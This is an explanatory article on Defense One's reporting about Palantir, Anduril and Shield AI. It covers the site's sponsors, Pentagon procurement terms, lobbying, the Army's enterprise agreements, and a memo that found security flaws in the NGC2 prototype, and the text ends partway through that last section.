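# Defense One's reporting on Palantir, Anduril and venture-backed defense firms

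## Defense One and how the Pentagon buys technology

Defense One is an American news website about defense policy, military technology and the companies that sell to the Pentagon. Atlantic Media, then the owner of *The Atlantic*, launched it in 2013. It covers a group of newer defense firms, chiefly Palantir, Anduril and Shield AI, which began with venture capital and sell software or autonomous systems to the military. To judge its reporting on them, a reader needs to know who writes for the site and who pays for it. It also helps to know some purchasing terms, because the dollar figure in a headline about a military contract is often not money the government has spent.

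### The site, its owner and its sponsors

The newsroom started with three people under its first executive editor, Kevin Baron, according to GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023), an anniversary article from the parent company. By 2023 the site drew well over a million page views a month. The newsroom is still small, with seven people listed, including Patrick Tucker, who edits science and technology coverage, and Lauren C. Williams, who edits business coverage. Defense One says it writes for military and security professionals, "stakeholders" and citizens.

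The anniversary article quotes an Army colonel who calls Defense One the publication that Army leaders read and cite most. The article closes by inviting sponsors to get in touch, so his praise deserves some discount. Still, it fits how the site's publisher, Daniela Fayer, explained the business in Digiday's *Atlantic Media takes a page from Quartz with Defense One*: "it's not about the quantity of people you're reaching, but the quality." Defense advertisers would rather reach one official who signs contracts than many ordinary readers.

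The parent company, GovExec, also publishes *Government Executive*, a news site for federal managers. According to Wikipedia's article *Government Executive*, Atlantic Media sold the group in 2020 to Growth Catalyst Partners, a private-equity firm. GovExec calls itself a platform "for companies serving the public sector" and offers to be their "growth partner in government". So contractors pay to reach the officials who read its sites, and they can also buy data on upcoming contracts and on their competitors. GovExec's *Defense spending is increasing 15%*, a sales page for defense companies, lists advertising, events, audience targeting and long-range budget forecasts together.

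Defense One's sponsors are most visible at its events. In its program for the June 2026 Tech Summit, Defense One (2026) labeled sessions by SAP, Maximus, Microsoft, Google Public Sector, Red Hat and OpenText "Underwriter". For an earlier summit, GovExec's *Defense One Tech Summit* offered top-tier underwriters 15 minutes on stage with their own speakers and content, their logo on the event materials, and the full registration list for sales calls afterwards. Reporters seem to stay out of these sessions. Two of the 2026 sessions paired a company speaker with someone from GovExec, and both times that person came from its research business. GovExec also sells space beside the news, and its *More government connections. Less spend* (2025) offered half-price sponsorship of breaking-news alerts from Defense One and its sister sites.

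Defense One's sponsored articles are easier to mistake for reporting. *Rapid alliances shape the future of defense* (2024) has a headline that could belong to a news analysis, and it opens with the Army secretary speaking at a conference. But a line near the top credits the defense contractor Leonardo DRS as presenter, the only executive quoted is that company's chief operating officer, and according to a note at the end, the editorial staff had no part in the article. A reader who sees the text in a search result or a pasted excerpt could easily miss both labels.

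Sponsors in Defense One's older listings of sponsored articles include Booz Allen Hamilton, Raytheon and Nvidia, and those in more recent listings include L3Harris and RTX. The drone maker Skydio has also sponsored Defense One. Palantir and Anduril do not appear in these listings, but this is weak evidence that they were not sponsors, because many entries do not include a company name.

People from the newer firms do appear at Defense One events. Tucker interviewed Anduril's president, Christian Brose, at the 2025 Tech Summit, and Defense One Radio (2025) released the conversation as a podcast. A month later, Defense One Radio (2025) ran a panel moderated by Williams that included Greg Little, a senior counselor at Palantir. Shield AI's president, Brandon Tseng, joined another of her panels in June 2026, in a session with no underwriter label. Nothing in the listings suggests that anyone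 paid for these appearances. Editors' interest in questioning executives publicly and executives' interest in reaching officials are enough to explain them.

None of this shows that advertising biases the coverage. Established contractors, which compete with Palantir and Anduril for some of the same money, are well represented among the sponsors, so any bias inferred from the sponsor list would have to start with them. The business model is, however, a reason for readers to check what kind of text they are reading.

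Defense One's opinion section, Ideas, needs the same check, since most of its essays come from outside the newsroom. Defense One's *Writers' Guidelines* call for 800 to 1,000 words that argue a point and end in recommendations for military leaders. The site pays freelancers only for original, reported articles, so an outside commentator usually writes for influence. Baron's favorite example, in the anniversary article, is an essay by the retired general John Allen urging the destruction of the Islamic State. Allen told him that he had handed President Obama a printed copy in the Oval Office. Writers are expected to address counterarguments and link to support for their claims, but the guidelines contain no rule on disclosing financial interests, though the editors may well ask about them. An Ideas essay by a company executive, or by an investor in the company, is therefore evidence of what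 that person wants, and it would be a mistake to cite its claims as Defense One's reporting.

Defense One and GovExec's other sites also run one another's articles. Those sites include Nextgov/FCW, which covers government technology, and Washington Technology, which GovTribe, the group's contract-data service, describes as a publication to help companies succeed in the federal market. A George Mason University press list shows Washington Technology carrying pieces in September 2025 by a Nextgov/FCW reporter and by Frank Konkel, GovExec's editor-in-chief. A Defense One article may therefore have been written first as business news for contractors, in which case it will focus on who won a contract and for how much, and perhaps less on whether the product works. An account that appears on two GovExec sites is still a single report.

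Some of the analysis on Defense One comes from Forecast International, a market-research firm that GovExec bought in January 2022. Growth Catalyst Partners' announcement, *GovExec Acquires Forecast International* (2022), presented the purchase as a way to help defense contractors bid for and win work. Forecast International's analysts know budget documents well and are often a good guide to what a line of spending means. But they write as forecasters for an industry, and their forecasts of demand for drones, for example, are not reporting on the drones themselves.

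### Palantir and Anduril

Alex Karp, the investor Peter Thiel and others started Palantir in 2003, and Karp is still its chief executive. The company's software brings an organization's scattered records into one system, where people can search and analyze them together. Wikipedia's article *Palantir* lists the flagship products as Gotham, for intelligence and defense, and Foundry, for companies and civilian agencies. The firm's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, is used for intelligence, planning and targeting. Venture capital funded Palantir until it listed its shares in 2020, and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, was an early backer.

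Palantir is now a very large company with a fairly small staff, 4,429 people in 2025. Gerut (2026) put its market value at about $430 billion in *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, a report on the third quarter of 2026. That quarter, Palantir earned $984 million from American companies and $953 million from the US government, the first time its US commercial revenue had exceeded its US government revenue. The government figure includes civilian agencies, so it overstates what the US military pays. Palantir expects revenue of about $8.5 billion for 2026, up from $4.48 billion in 2025.

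Anduril is younger than Palantir and builds hardware. Palmer Luckey, who had earlier sold the virtual-reality company Oculus to Facebook, founded it with four others in 2017. Contrary Research, which writes for investors and is openly enthusiastic about the company, names Lattice and Arsenal as Anduril's two core products. Lattice is software that connects sensors, drones and weapons and shows their data in one place. Arsenal is a manufacturing system, and Anduril is building a five-million-square-foot factory in Ohio around it. Its other products include missiles, rocket motors, aerial drones and autonomous submarines.

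Anduril's size is harder to measure because the company is still private. Its 2025 revenue was $2.2 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *Anduril洽谈融资估值有望达1000亿美元* (2026). Investors put in $5 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $61 billion. In July, Jeans and Wang (2026) reported in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* that the company was negotiating a valuation comparable to those of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin. By October, it was valued at $90 billion, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*. That valuation came from a $1.3 billion sale of employees' shares at $94.80 each, according to Ramesh (2026) in *Anduril sets $90 billion valuation in employee share sale*.

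A private valuation of this kind takes the price that some buyers accepted for a small slice of the shares and multiplies it across the whole company. Palantir's comes from daily trading on a stock exchange. And $90 billion is about forty times what Anduril took in during 2025, so most of it is a bet on sales the company has yet to make. (Shield AI, at $12.7 billion by Fortune's account, is smaller again.)

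### Requirement first or product first

Traditionally, a military purchase begins when one of the services works out what it lacks and writes a requirement, a document that sets out what the new equipment must do, such as how far a missile must fly. Officials approve the requirement and then seek money for it in a budget that Congress has to pass. Companies compete for a contract to develop the equipment, and the winner designs it and builds prototypes at the government's expense. Often the terms are "cost-plus", meaning that the government reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee. If the tests go well, the service signs another contract for production. For a major weapon, the whole process can take well over a decade. The company that holds the main contract with the government is the prime contractor, and "the primes" usually means the large established ones such as Lockheed Martin.

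Palantir and Anduril prefer to guess what the military will want, build it with private money, and offer the finished product for sale. If they guess wrong, their investors bear the loss.

This approach appeals to buyers because officials can try the product before they commit to it and don't have to wait for a requirement to move slowly through the Pentagon. A fixed price also gives the company a reason to keep its costs down, which cost-plus terms mostly don't. Congress has favored this approach since at least 1994, when it passed a law requiring agencies to prefer commercial products where practicable.

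Buying privately developed products has drawbacks that tend to appear later. Under a cost-plus contract, government auditors can see what the work cost. The seller of a commercial product generally doesn't have to certify its costs, so officials judge the price by what other customers pay, which doesn't help much when the military is the only customer. The company also usually keeps the rights to its code and designs, which can make it expensive to switch to a rival years later. Private investors also look for a return within a few years, so nobody will build something like a nuclear submarine without a government contract.

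In practice, firms combine the two routes. The newer firms take government development money when it is available, and the prime contractors spend some of their own money on research.

### What a contract figure means

Suppose a fictional company, Harbor Software, sells a program for tracking spare parts. The Army signs an enterprise agreement, a single contract that lets many offices order Harbor's products on fixed terms and at fixed prices. The agreement runs for ten years and has a contract ceiling of $500 million, the most the Army can spend under it. When it signs, the Army has paid Harbor little or nothing. Then a depot in Texas places a task order, a single purchase under the agreement, for $4 million, and a brigade in Germany places one for $1 million. The government has now committed $5 million, one percent of the ceiling.

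The headline "Harbor wins $500 million Army contract" would be defensible, but it would mislead readers about Harbor's income because $500 million is only the contract's ceiling. Orders might reach that amount by year ten or stop at $5 million.

The agreement sets out how an office buys the software, but not where the office finds the money. As long as the depot and the brigade pay out of whatever they can spare, Harbor can't count on that money next year. If the Army makes the parts tracker a program of record, it gets its own continuing place in the Pentagon's budget. Congress can still cut it, but someone requests the money every year, and offices start to plan around the product.

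### The dinner in 1993

To explain why the Pentagon has so few companies to buy from, the newer firms often point to a 1993 dinner and the mergers that followed. With the Cold War over, Defense Secretary Les Aspin hosted the heads of the big defense companies at the Pentagon, where his deputy, William Perry, told them that budgets would fall and that the government would not keep all of them in business. Norman Augustine, who ran Martin Marietta, called the dinner the Last Supper. Northrop bought Grumman the next year, Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995, and Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997. By the usual count, the number of prime contractors fell from 51 to five.

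The Pentagon is also worried about the effects of consolidation. Axios' *Future of Defense* cites a 2022 official review of competition among suppliers, which warned of "serious consequences for national security". Shortform's *The Companies Changing Warfare Forever* (2026) summarizes a podcast on which executives of Palantir and Anduril discussed consolidation and globalization as causes of the country's fragile supply chains. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, has called for a "defense Reformation", a phrase the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes in an account of the industry's campaign for faster buying and less regulation. In *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Sankar (2025) praised the chairman's bill to overhaul defense purchasing.

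The mergers did happen, and a buyer with five sellers is in a weak position. The dinner's role is less clear, since shrinking budgets would have pushed companies together anyway. The story is also convenient for the people who now tell it. It is a good argument for letting more companies compete, and Palantir and Anduril can fairly use it to ask for a chance to bid. But the number of primes left in 1997 has no bearing on whether their products deserve to win.

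## The December 2024 alliances, lobbying and the case for software firms

In December 2024, about a month after Donald Trump won his second term, several newer defense firms announced partnerships within days of one another. In Defense One's *Are AI defense firms about to eat the Pentagon?*, Patrick Tucker suggested this was a sign that software firms might be about to take over the influence that established contractors have long had. His text is more cautious than the headline, and his forecast is about influence, which is harder to measure than money.

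### The partnerships and the defense bill

Tucker thought the partnership between Palantir and Anduril was the most significant because the two sell somewhat competing products for combining battlefield data. Palantir held the contract for Maven, and Anduril sold Lattice. A day earlier, Palantir had expanded an existing partnership with Shield AI, whose piloting software competes with Anduril's. Anduril also partnered with Oracle to analyze data from its autonomous systems close to the battlefield, and with Archer to develop hybrid-propulsion aircraft. Palantir's other new partnership, with the much older contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, covered AI tools for logistics and autonomous systems.

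Partnerships between rivals matter because military software is of little use if it can't exchange data with other systems. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) quotes Christian Brose, now at Anduril, who wrote in 2020 of service members copying information by hand from one machine to another. Combining two companies' products is also hard. In an exercise off California, the Navy struggled to coordinate BlackSea Technologies' drone boats using Anduril's Lattice and had to call a safety stand-down, according to the Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI*. If Palantir and Anduril decide between themselves how drones and intelligence software exchange data, other drone makers may have to adopt the same approach. The military would then get products that work together but might have fewer sellers to choose from.

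Tucker connected the partnerships to the 2025 defense authorization bill, which had just passed the House but was not yet law. By his account, Section 1532 called for more secure, high-performance computing to train AI, partly through commercial cloud providers. Section 236 called for the Pentagon to work more closely with companies and universities. Section 1521 directed the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to replace obsolete data formats with modern, shared ones, and Section 233 required a strategy for using AI to organize and index data.

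He called the partnerships "directly relevant" to the two sections on data. This is plausible, because firms that have already agreed on how to exchange data have an advantage when an office starts choosing standards. But it is his inference, and he gave no evidence that the companies had asked for these sections or had formed partnerships because of them. He also wrote that the companies "excel" in the areas the bill favors, but cited no test or customer to support this.

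Most of the people Tucker quoted were not talking to Defense One. Byron Callan, an analyst at Capital Alpha Partners, had told another publication that software was "going to eat the military too". Alex Karp's boast that "a juggernaut is emerging" came from a letter to Palantir's investors, and the phrase "AI military-industrial complex" came from GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* (2024). Doug Beck, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, was speaking at a public forum. The only other person quoted was an unnamed defense official. Anduril and Palantir did not respond to requests for comment, and Tucker quoted no one from the established contractors or any skeptics of the forecast.

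Beck argued that the Pentagon doesn't encourage the behavior it needs from companies by defining exactly what it wants and putting more money behind those definitions. He would rather announce broad areas in which the Pentagon will keep buying, such as AI, autonomy, space and biotech, and let companies work out what to build, which he hoped would lead them to compete. Tucker noted that it was not yet clear how the partnerships would fit with that hope. Beck's approach depends on several firms making different guesses about what the military needs, and the Pentagon may get only one if the likeliest competitors have agreed in advance who makes what.

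The unnamed official called Anduril and Palantir the "success stories of the defense-tech movement". He also said he would not be surprised if the partnerships were "a play to shape the next administration's approach" to buying technology. This was speculation, but the next administration largely did what the firms wanted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the Pentagon's main process for approving detailed requirements, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported, and Congress moved buyers from single programs to portfolios of related ones. But Beck, who held his post under President Biden, had wanted something similar, and the Bulletin traces the changes through two decades and both parties. The partnerships may therefore have made little difference, even if the official was right about the motive.

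### Shield AI

Brandon Tseng, a former Navy SEAL, co-founded Shield AI in 2015 and is its president. Gary Steele is chief executive. The company's main product is Hivemind, which S&P Global describes as software that can fly drones and fighter jets without GPS, communications or a remote pilot. An ordinary drone needs satellite signals to find its position and a radio link to receive orders, and an enemy can jam both. Hivemind relies on the aircraft's own sensors instead. Shield AI also makes the V-BAT surveillance drone and is developing the X-BAT, a software-piloted fighter jet that takes off vertically.

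Ukraine has been the hardest public trial of Shield AI's products. Drones that American start-ups sent there proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to defeat with fairly basic jamming, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. Shield AI's V-BAT eventually did better. Fortune (2025) reported that it passed rigorous Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of reworking in 2024. In 2025 it flew more than 35 missions and identified more than 200 Russian targets, by the company's count. Passing the tests is good evidence that Shield AI can fix a product under pressure. But 35 missions is less than one a week, in a war that uses drones in enormous numbers, and the number of targets identified doesn't show how many of them Ukraine hit.

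Shield AI has gained American buyers gradually. It won Navy and Coast Guard drone contracts in 2024. *Shield AI joins USAF CCA programme as mission autonomy provider* (Singsit, 2026) reports that the Air Force chose the company in February 2026 to supply autonomy software for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In October the Navy added $150 million to an existing X-BAT agreement, bringing the combined investment by company and government to $400 million (Shield AI, 2026). Steele said in early November that the X-BAT jet would fly before the end of the year.

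Investors have moved much faster than Shield AI's buyers. S&P Global put the company's valuation at $2.7 billion in 2024, and Fortune put it at $5.6 billion in 2025. In March 2026 it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12.7 billion, partly to buy the simulation company Aechelon (Shield AI, 2026). In November the valuation reached $28.8 billion, when the company agreed to buy the radar maker Echodyne for up to $5.3 billion. To help pay for Echodyne, it is raising $1 billion each in ordinary and structured equity and $500 million in debt, according to *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors will provide this money only if the purchase closes, which the company expects in early 2027, so the $28.8 billion valuation is still conditional. All of Shield AI's end users so far have been governments, yet in July 2026 Fortune (2026) counted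 it among the firms that have military contracts but no program of record.

Tseng says humans must decide whether to use lethal force. He called it "100% a human decision" in an interview for Masters of Scale's *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, and cited his own experience of making it. He also predicted that every modern military would announce a million-drone force within five years, and said two engineers could now build an AI pilot for a one-way attack drone in under two weeks. Pentagon policy is looser than his principle suggests. The Brennan Center explains that it permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, if senior officials find that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment".

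He did not say when the human has to decide. If an enemy has jammed the radio link, nobody can approve a strike at the last moment. A person would have to decide before launch, perhaps by choosing an area and a type of vehicle, and the software would then pick the particular vehicle. People would disagree about whether that counts as a human decision, and his statement fits either view.

Tucker had a chance to press Tseng on this when he interviewed him for episode 182 of the Defense One Radio podcast, released on June 6, 2025. The episode was part of a series that Defense One (2025) made as media partner of the GLOBSEC Forum, a security conference in Prague. The episode page has a short description, about industry trends and challenges, but no transcript, so a reader who wants to cite Tseng's answers has to listen to the recording.

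### Lobbying, hiring and the Army Reserve

Searches turned up no Defense One report or signed commentary on the firms' lobbying, their movement of staff or the commissioning of their executives, though some may exist. Defense One's *2024 in review* (2024) does list Tucker's article next to Lauren C. Williams's interview with Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, about eighteen changes his company wants at the Pentagon. The figures come from other outlets and from research groups, several of which are critical of the arms industry.

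According to the Brennan Center, Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million on lobbying in 2025 and RTX $10.6 million, while Palantir spent $4.4 million and Anduril $1.7 million. The Palantir figure looks too low, since quarterly filings collected by Legis1 total $4.48 million for the last three quarters of 2025 alone, and Congress.wiki lists about $6.0 million for four filings, apparently from the same year. Palantir spent another $4.06 million in the first half of 2026.

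The established contractors still spend more, but Palantir spends a lot for its size. Even on the lower figure, it laid out at least thirty times as much on lobbying per dollar of Pentagon revenue as Lockheed did. (Part of this is unavoidable, because a small contractor needs lobbyists too, and Palantir also sells to civilian agencies.)

By the Bulletin's count, nine AI firms with Pentagon business and their employees gave about 60 percent more in campaign donations in 2024 than in 2022 to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy. Leading the Future, a political fund that investors and AI companies set up in August 2025, has pledged a larger sum, more than $100 million for the 2026 elections, according to KEYT. Its backers include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. The fund mainly opposes limits on AI in general, so its money is only weak evidence of an attempt to steer military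 contracts.

People move between government and these firms in both directions. After the 2024 election, Palantir took on Miller Strategies, a lobbying firm with ties to Trump, and reportedly hired a former House speaker's chief of staff as head of global policy, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. In September 2025 the Senate confirmed Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, as undersecretary of the Army, responsible for its acquisition strategy. He said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances. His superior, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, already leaned toward the newer firms. Breaking Defense (2025) quoted Driscoll as saying he would count it a success if one of the prime contractors was out of business within two years and the rest were stronger.

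On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, according to Joint Base San Antonio. They were Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, an adviser at Thinking Machines Lab. They kept their civilian jobs and advise the Army part-time in a new unit, Detachment 201. A year later, three more executives joined from Cloudflare, Sutter Hill Ventures and the founding team of Facebook's AI research arm.

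One concern is that Sankar could help steer Army money to Palantir. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) reported that under the Army's safeguards, the officers have no part in choosing vendors, must recuse themselves from anything that affects their financial interests, and need a legal review of each task. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said Sankar could not work on AI programs as a reservist and had instead helped manage talent.

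Those rules deal reasonably well with the risk that officers will influence their own companies' contracts, but less well with advice that increases demand for a whole category of product. The Army credits the first four officers with influencing work on autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, and a company can gain from such advice without anyone discussing its contracts. The officers' financial disclosures are also confidential, so outsiders have to rely on the Army's assurance that the recusals work.

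### Market value and Pentagon money

Tucker supported his forecast by noting that Palantir had passed Lockheed Martin in market value in November 2024. Palantir's market value has since grown to about $430 billion. But that figure reflects investors' expectations of future sales, many of them commercial, and the Pentagon's actual spending follows a very different pattern.

By the Brennan Center's count, Lockheed took in $76 billion from defense contracts in fiscal 2025 and RTX $35 billion, while Anduril took in $912 million and Palantir $903 million. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Spending Surge in Fiscal 2025 Set Contracting Record* (2026) puts the Pentagon's unclassified contract obligations that year at $521 billion. By those figures, Palantir and Anduril together received about a third of one percent of the total, and Lockheed nearly 15 percent.

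A wider count gives a similar result. Federal obligations to the 100 companies on the Silicon Valley Defense Group's list of privately backed security firms rose 22 percent in fiscal 2025, to $4.3 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY ‘25* (2026). Even if the Pentagon accounted for all of it, the total would be less than one percent of its contract spending.

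These counts probably miss some of the newer firms' income because they leave out classified work, and the usual public database does not include "other transactions", the flexible agreements that many of these firms prefer. The counts are also becoming outdated. Palantir's US government revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone, including civilian agencies, was higher than its Pentagon total for all of fiscal 2025.

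The best evidence for Tucker's view is the newer firms' growth. In a typical year between 2016 and 2025, Palantir's defense revenue rose by 54 percent and Anduril's by 143 percent. But even at 54 percent a year, Palantir would need more than ten years to match Lockheed's 2025 revenue, and few companies grow that fast for that long. By late 2026 the newer firms had gained considerable influence over how the Pentagon buys but had taken very little revenue from the established contractors.

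### Whether the newer firms improve procurement

Supporters of the newer firms see the same small share as the problem. The Reagan Foundation calls it alarming that less than one percent of Pentagon contract spending goes to the top defense technology companies. Supporters argue first that the Pentagon should buy faster. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained in The Economist's *Defence upstarts Anduril, Palantir and SpaceX are changing how the United States* about firing million-dollar missiles at $50,000 drones. The Pentagon will keep doing this as long as it needs years to approve something cheaper.

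Other transactions are one remedy. They bypass the standard contracting rules, and a successful prototype can go into production without a second competition. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024.

Critics answer that some of the skipped steps served a purpose. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Obama and encouraged some of these agreements, told the Bulletin that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department didn't know how many of the agreements it had. Most of the money has gone to the prime contractors, so the method has helped newcomers less than its supporters hoped. Speed seems worth the risk for small drones, since jamming changes quickly and the effects of a bad purchase don't last long. The argument for speed is weaker for software that a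 whole military service will depend on for ten years.

The firms also point to the private money at risk. Venture investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook. Critics have replied in Tech Policy Press that investors who need a quick return push companies to exaggerate. A venture investor's essay for CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, partly supports this criticism. It argues that returns depend on steady demand from the Pentagon and Congress that outlasts changes of administration. This gives investors who take the early risk a strong reason to lobby for the government to bear the later risk.

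The two sides disagree most about competition. More bidders should mean better prices, and the Pentagon needs more of them after decades of mergers. The Brennan Center fears that one set of dominant suppliers will replace another, because a handful of technology firms have received much of the military's AI spending so far. In fiscal 2025 Palantir won 40 percent of the unclassified money spent through the "commercial solutions opening", a purchasing method meant to attract newcomers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). That figure supports the fear less than it seems to, because the 40 percent came to only $27 million, most of it from a single award.

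The firms reasonably reply that companies with a fraction of one percent of the budget can hardly dominate it. The list of privately backed firms is also getting more varied, and includes makers of autonomous boats, hypersonic missiles and nuclear batteries, according to Axios' *Defense-tech diversifies as "voracious" investors pour in* (2026). But a share of the whole budget, which also pays for ships and fuel, is a poor measure of power over one kind of software. Shield AI relies on Palantir for key components of its technology, according to the Brennan Center, so Palantir can benefit when Shield AI wins a contract. The December 2024 partnerships strengthened ties like this, which a buyer would miss by counting the two companies as separate competitors.

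## The Army's large purchasing agreements with Palantir and Anduril

In June 2016 Palantir sued the Army for trying to develop something that Palantir believed it already sold. The Army had asked companies to bid for a cost-plus contract to develop the next version of its main intelligence system. Palantir sold a finished product at a fixed price, so it could not make a valid bid. Judge Horn found in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016) that the Army had not properly checked, as federal law requires, whether a commercial product would meet its needs. She barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had. An appeals court upheld her order in September 2018 (Justia, *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States*, 2018). Federal News Network reported that the courts required the Army only to consider commercial products seriously, not to buy Palantir's software.

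### The Palantir agreement

On July 31, 2025, the Army signed an enterprise agreement with Palantir that merged 75 contracts into one, worth up to $10 billion over up to ten years. Defense One's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* presented it as the first of many. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told reporters that separate offices and commands had bought big software packages over several years, with uneven results, and that he was working on similar deals with other vendors. Danielle Moyer of Army Contracting Command explained the merger by asking whether the Army, when it has several contracts with one company, has bought the same thing more than once at different prices.

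The Army's press release gives details that the article lacks. Only 15 of the 75 contracts were prime contracts, and the other 60 were "related" ones (U.S. Army, 2025). The Army had made some purchases through resellers, and buying directly avoids their fees. The agreement also sets discounts based on how much the Army buys.

Defense One properly described the $10 billion figure as a cap and the deal as "potentially worth" that much. It was less careful in describing the agreement as "won by Palantir", because the agreement merged Palantir's own contracts and no rival could have won it.

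The article quotes only Garciga and Moyer, both explaining a deal their own offices had made. It omits what the Army had been paying under the 75 contracts and how large the discounts are, both of which are needed to calculate the savings. It also omits that the Army has to spend a minimum amount, which Moyer disclosed in remarks that DefenseScoop reported. A competitor could have explained whether the agreement would make selling to the Army harder. The article should also have covered what would happen to the Army's data and custom tools if the Army stopped using Palantir.

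Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) noted that four months before the Palantir deal, the Army had abruptly canceled plans for a different software purchase, also worth up to $10 billion. Defense One's readers might have wanted to know whether Palantir would now get some of that work.

### The Anduril agreement

In March 2026 the Army signed a similar agreement with Anduril, with a five-year base period, an option for five more years and a ceiling of $20 billion. It covers hardware, computing and support as well as Lattice. Defense One does not seem to have published its own report on the deal. The article that turned up in searches, *Army, Anduril enter into new $20B enterprise agreement*, ran on its sister site Nextgov. It quotes only the Army's press release and leaves out the deal's most immediate purpose, defense against drones. A Pentagon counter-drone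 task force had pushed for the agreement because it wanted one command system for everyone, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities*.

Nextgov reported that the Army was merging "all 120 of its contracts" with Anduril, but the U.S. Army (2026) had described more than 120 "procurement actions" managed by the whole department, a looser category. The Army's own counts are also hard to reconcile. Breaking Defense's *Army awards Anduril counter-drone task order* reported that, around the same time, the Army announced that 14 enterprise contracts had replaced 118 separate ones. But Palantir's 75 and Anduril's 120 already add up to 195. Either the Army left Anduril out of the 118 or it was counting different things.

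### Ceilings and orders

Fortune (2026) described the Anduril agreement as a sign that the Pentagon was placing "big bets" on a few companies. But Matthew Steckman, Anduril's president and chief business officer, told reporters that although people had been congratulating the company on making $20 billion, "there's no money attached to it". He called the agreement an ordering guide.

The first task order, announced three days after the agreement, was for $87 million of counter-drone software, about 0.4 percent of the ceiling reported in headlines. A gap this wide is normal at the start. In September 2026 the Pentagon announced ten counter-drone awards worth billions but had committed $50 million, less than one percent, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*.

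Averaged over its full term, Palantir's ceiling is $1 billion a year, about a tenth more than the Brennan Center's fiscal 2025 total for the company across the whole Pentagon. Anduril's ceiling averages $2 billion a year, more than double the center's total for that company. The Army could therefore reach Palantir's ceiling with fairly modest growth in spending, but Anduril would have to sell far more than it does now to reach its own.

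Anduril's next big contract was for NGC2, the Army's program to replace its battlefield data and communications systems. Ceder (2026) reported in *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* that the Army awarded the contract on September 30, 2026, with a ceiling of $1.8 billion over five years. The base period is worth $162.8 million, about 9 percent of the ceiling, and the rest depends on whether the Army exercises its options.

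It is unclear whether this contract falls under the $20 billion enterprise agreement. The Army chose Anduril to lead the NGC2 data layer in June. Officials gave no price because they had made that award under the enterprise agreement, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026). The September contract pays for the same work, so it probably falls under the agreement too. But *Army Taps Anduril for Up to $1.8B NGC2 Data Layer Rollout* (McMiler, 2026) listed the enterprise agreement among Anduril's "other Army work", and an Army spokesperson had nothing to add when DefenseScoop asked about the award.

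If the NGC2 contract is an order under the agreement, its $1.8 billion is already part of the $20 billion ceiling, and adding the two figures would overstate the value of Anduril's contracts. In that case, the two commitments would total about $250 million, or 1.2 percent of the ceiling, though the Army may have placed smaller orders without announcing them.

Production orders are a firmer sign of demand. In September 2026, the Army ordered eight more TITAN vehicles for $192 million, with $127 million going to Palantir and $65 million to Anduril, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*. The vehicles are mobile ground stations that use AI to sort sensor data and suggest targets.

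### NGC2 and the security memo

NGC2 is a good test of fast buying because the Army gave soldiers an early version within months and planned to fix it while they used it. In July 2025 the Army awarded a team led by Anduril $99.6 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division over 11 months, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). Palantir and Microsoft were on the team. The Army later paid a team led by Lockheed Martin to try a different data layer with the 25th Infantry Division, partly to increase competition, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation Command and Control*. The data layer lets applications, sensors and weapons share information, and everything else in the system relies on it.

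On September 5, seven weeks after the Anduril award, Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo calling the prototype "very high risk". Chiulli was chief technology officer in Garciga's office. Breaking Defense obtained the memo first, and a Reuters report, carried as BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, gives its main findings:

- Any authorized user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need.
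- The system kept no log of what users did.
- It hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked for security. One of them had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three more each had over 200 possible flaws still to be assessed.

These findings imply that a soldier cleared only for supply records could have read classified intelligence, and nobody could have found out afterwards. Chiulli thought an enemy could probably get into the system and stay there unnoticed. He thought the pace of the work was one cause, describing "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (quoted by Pomerleau in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

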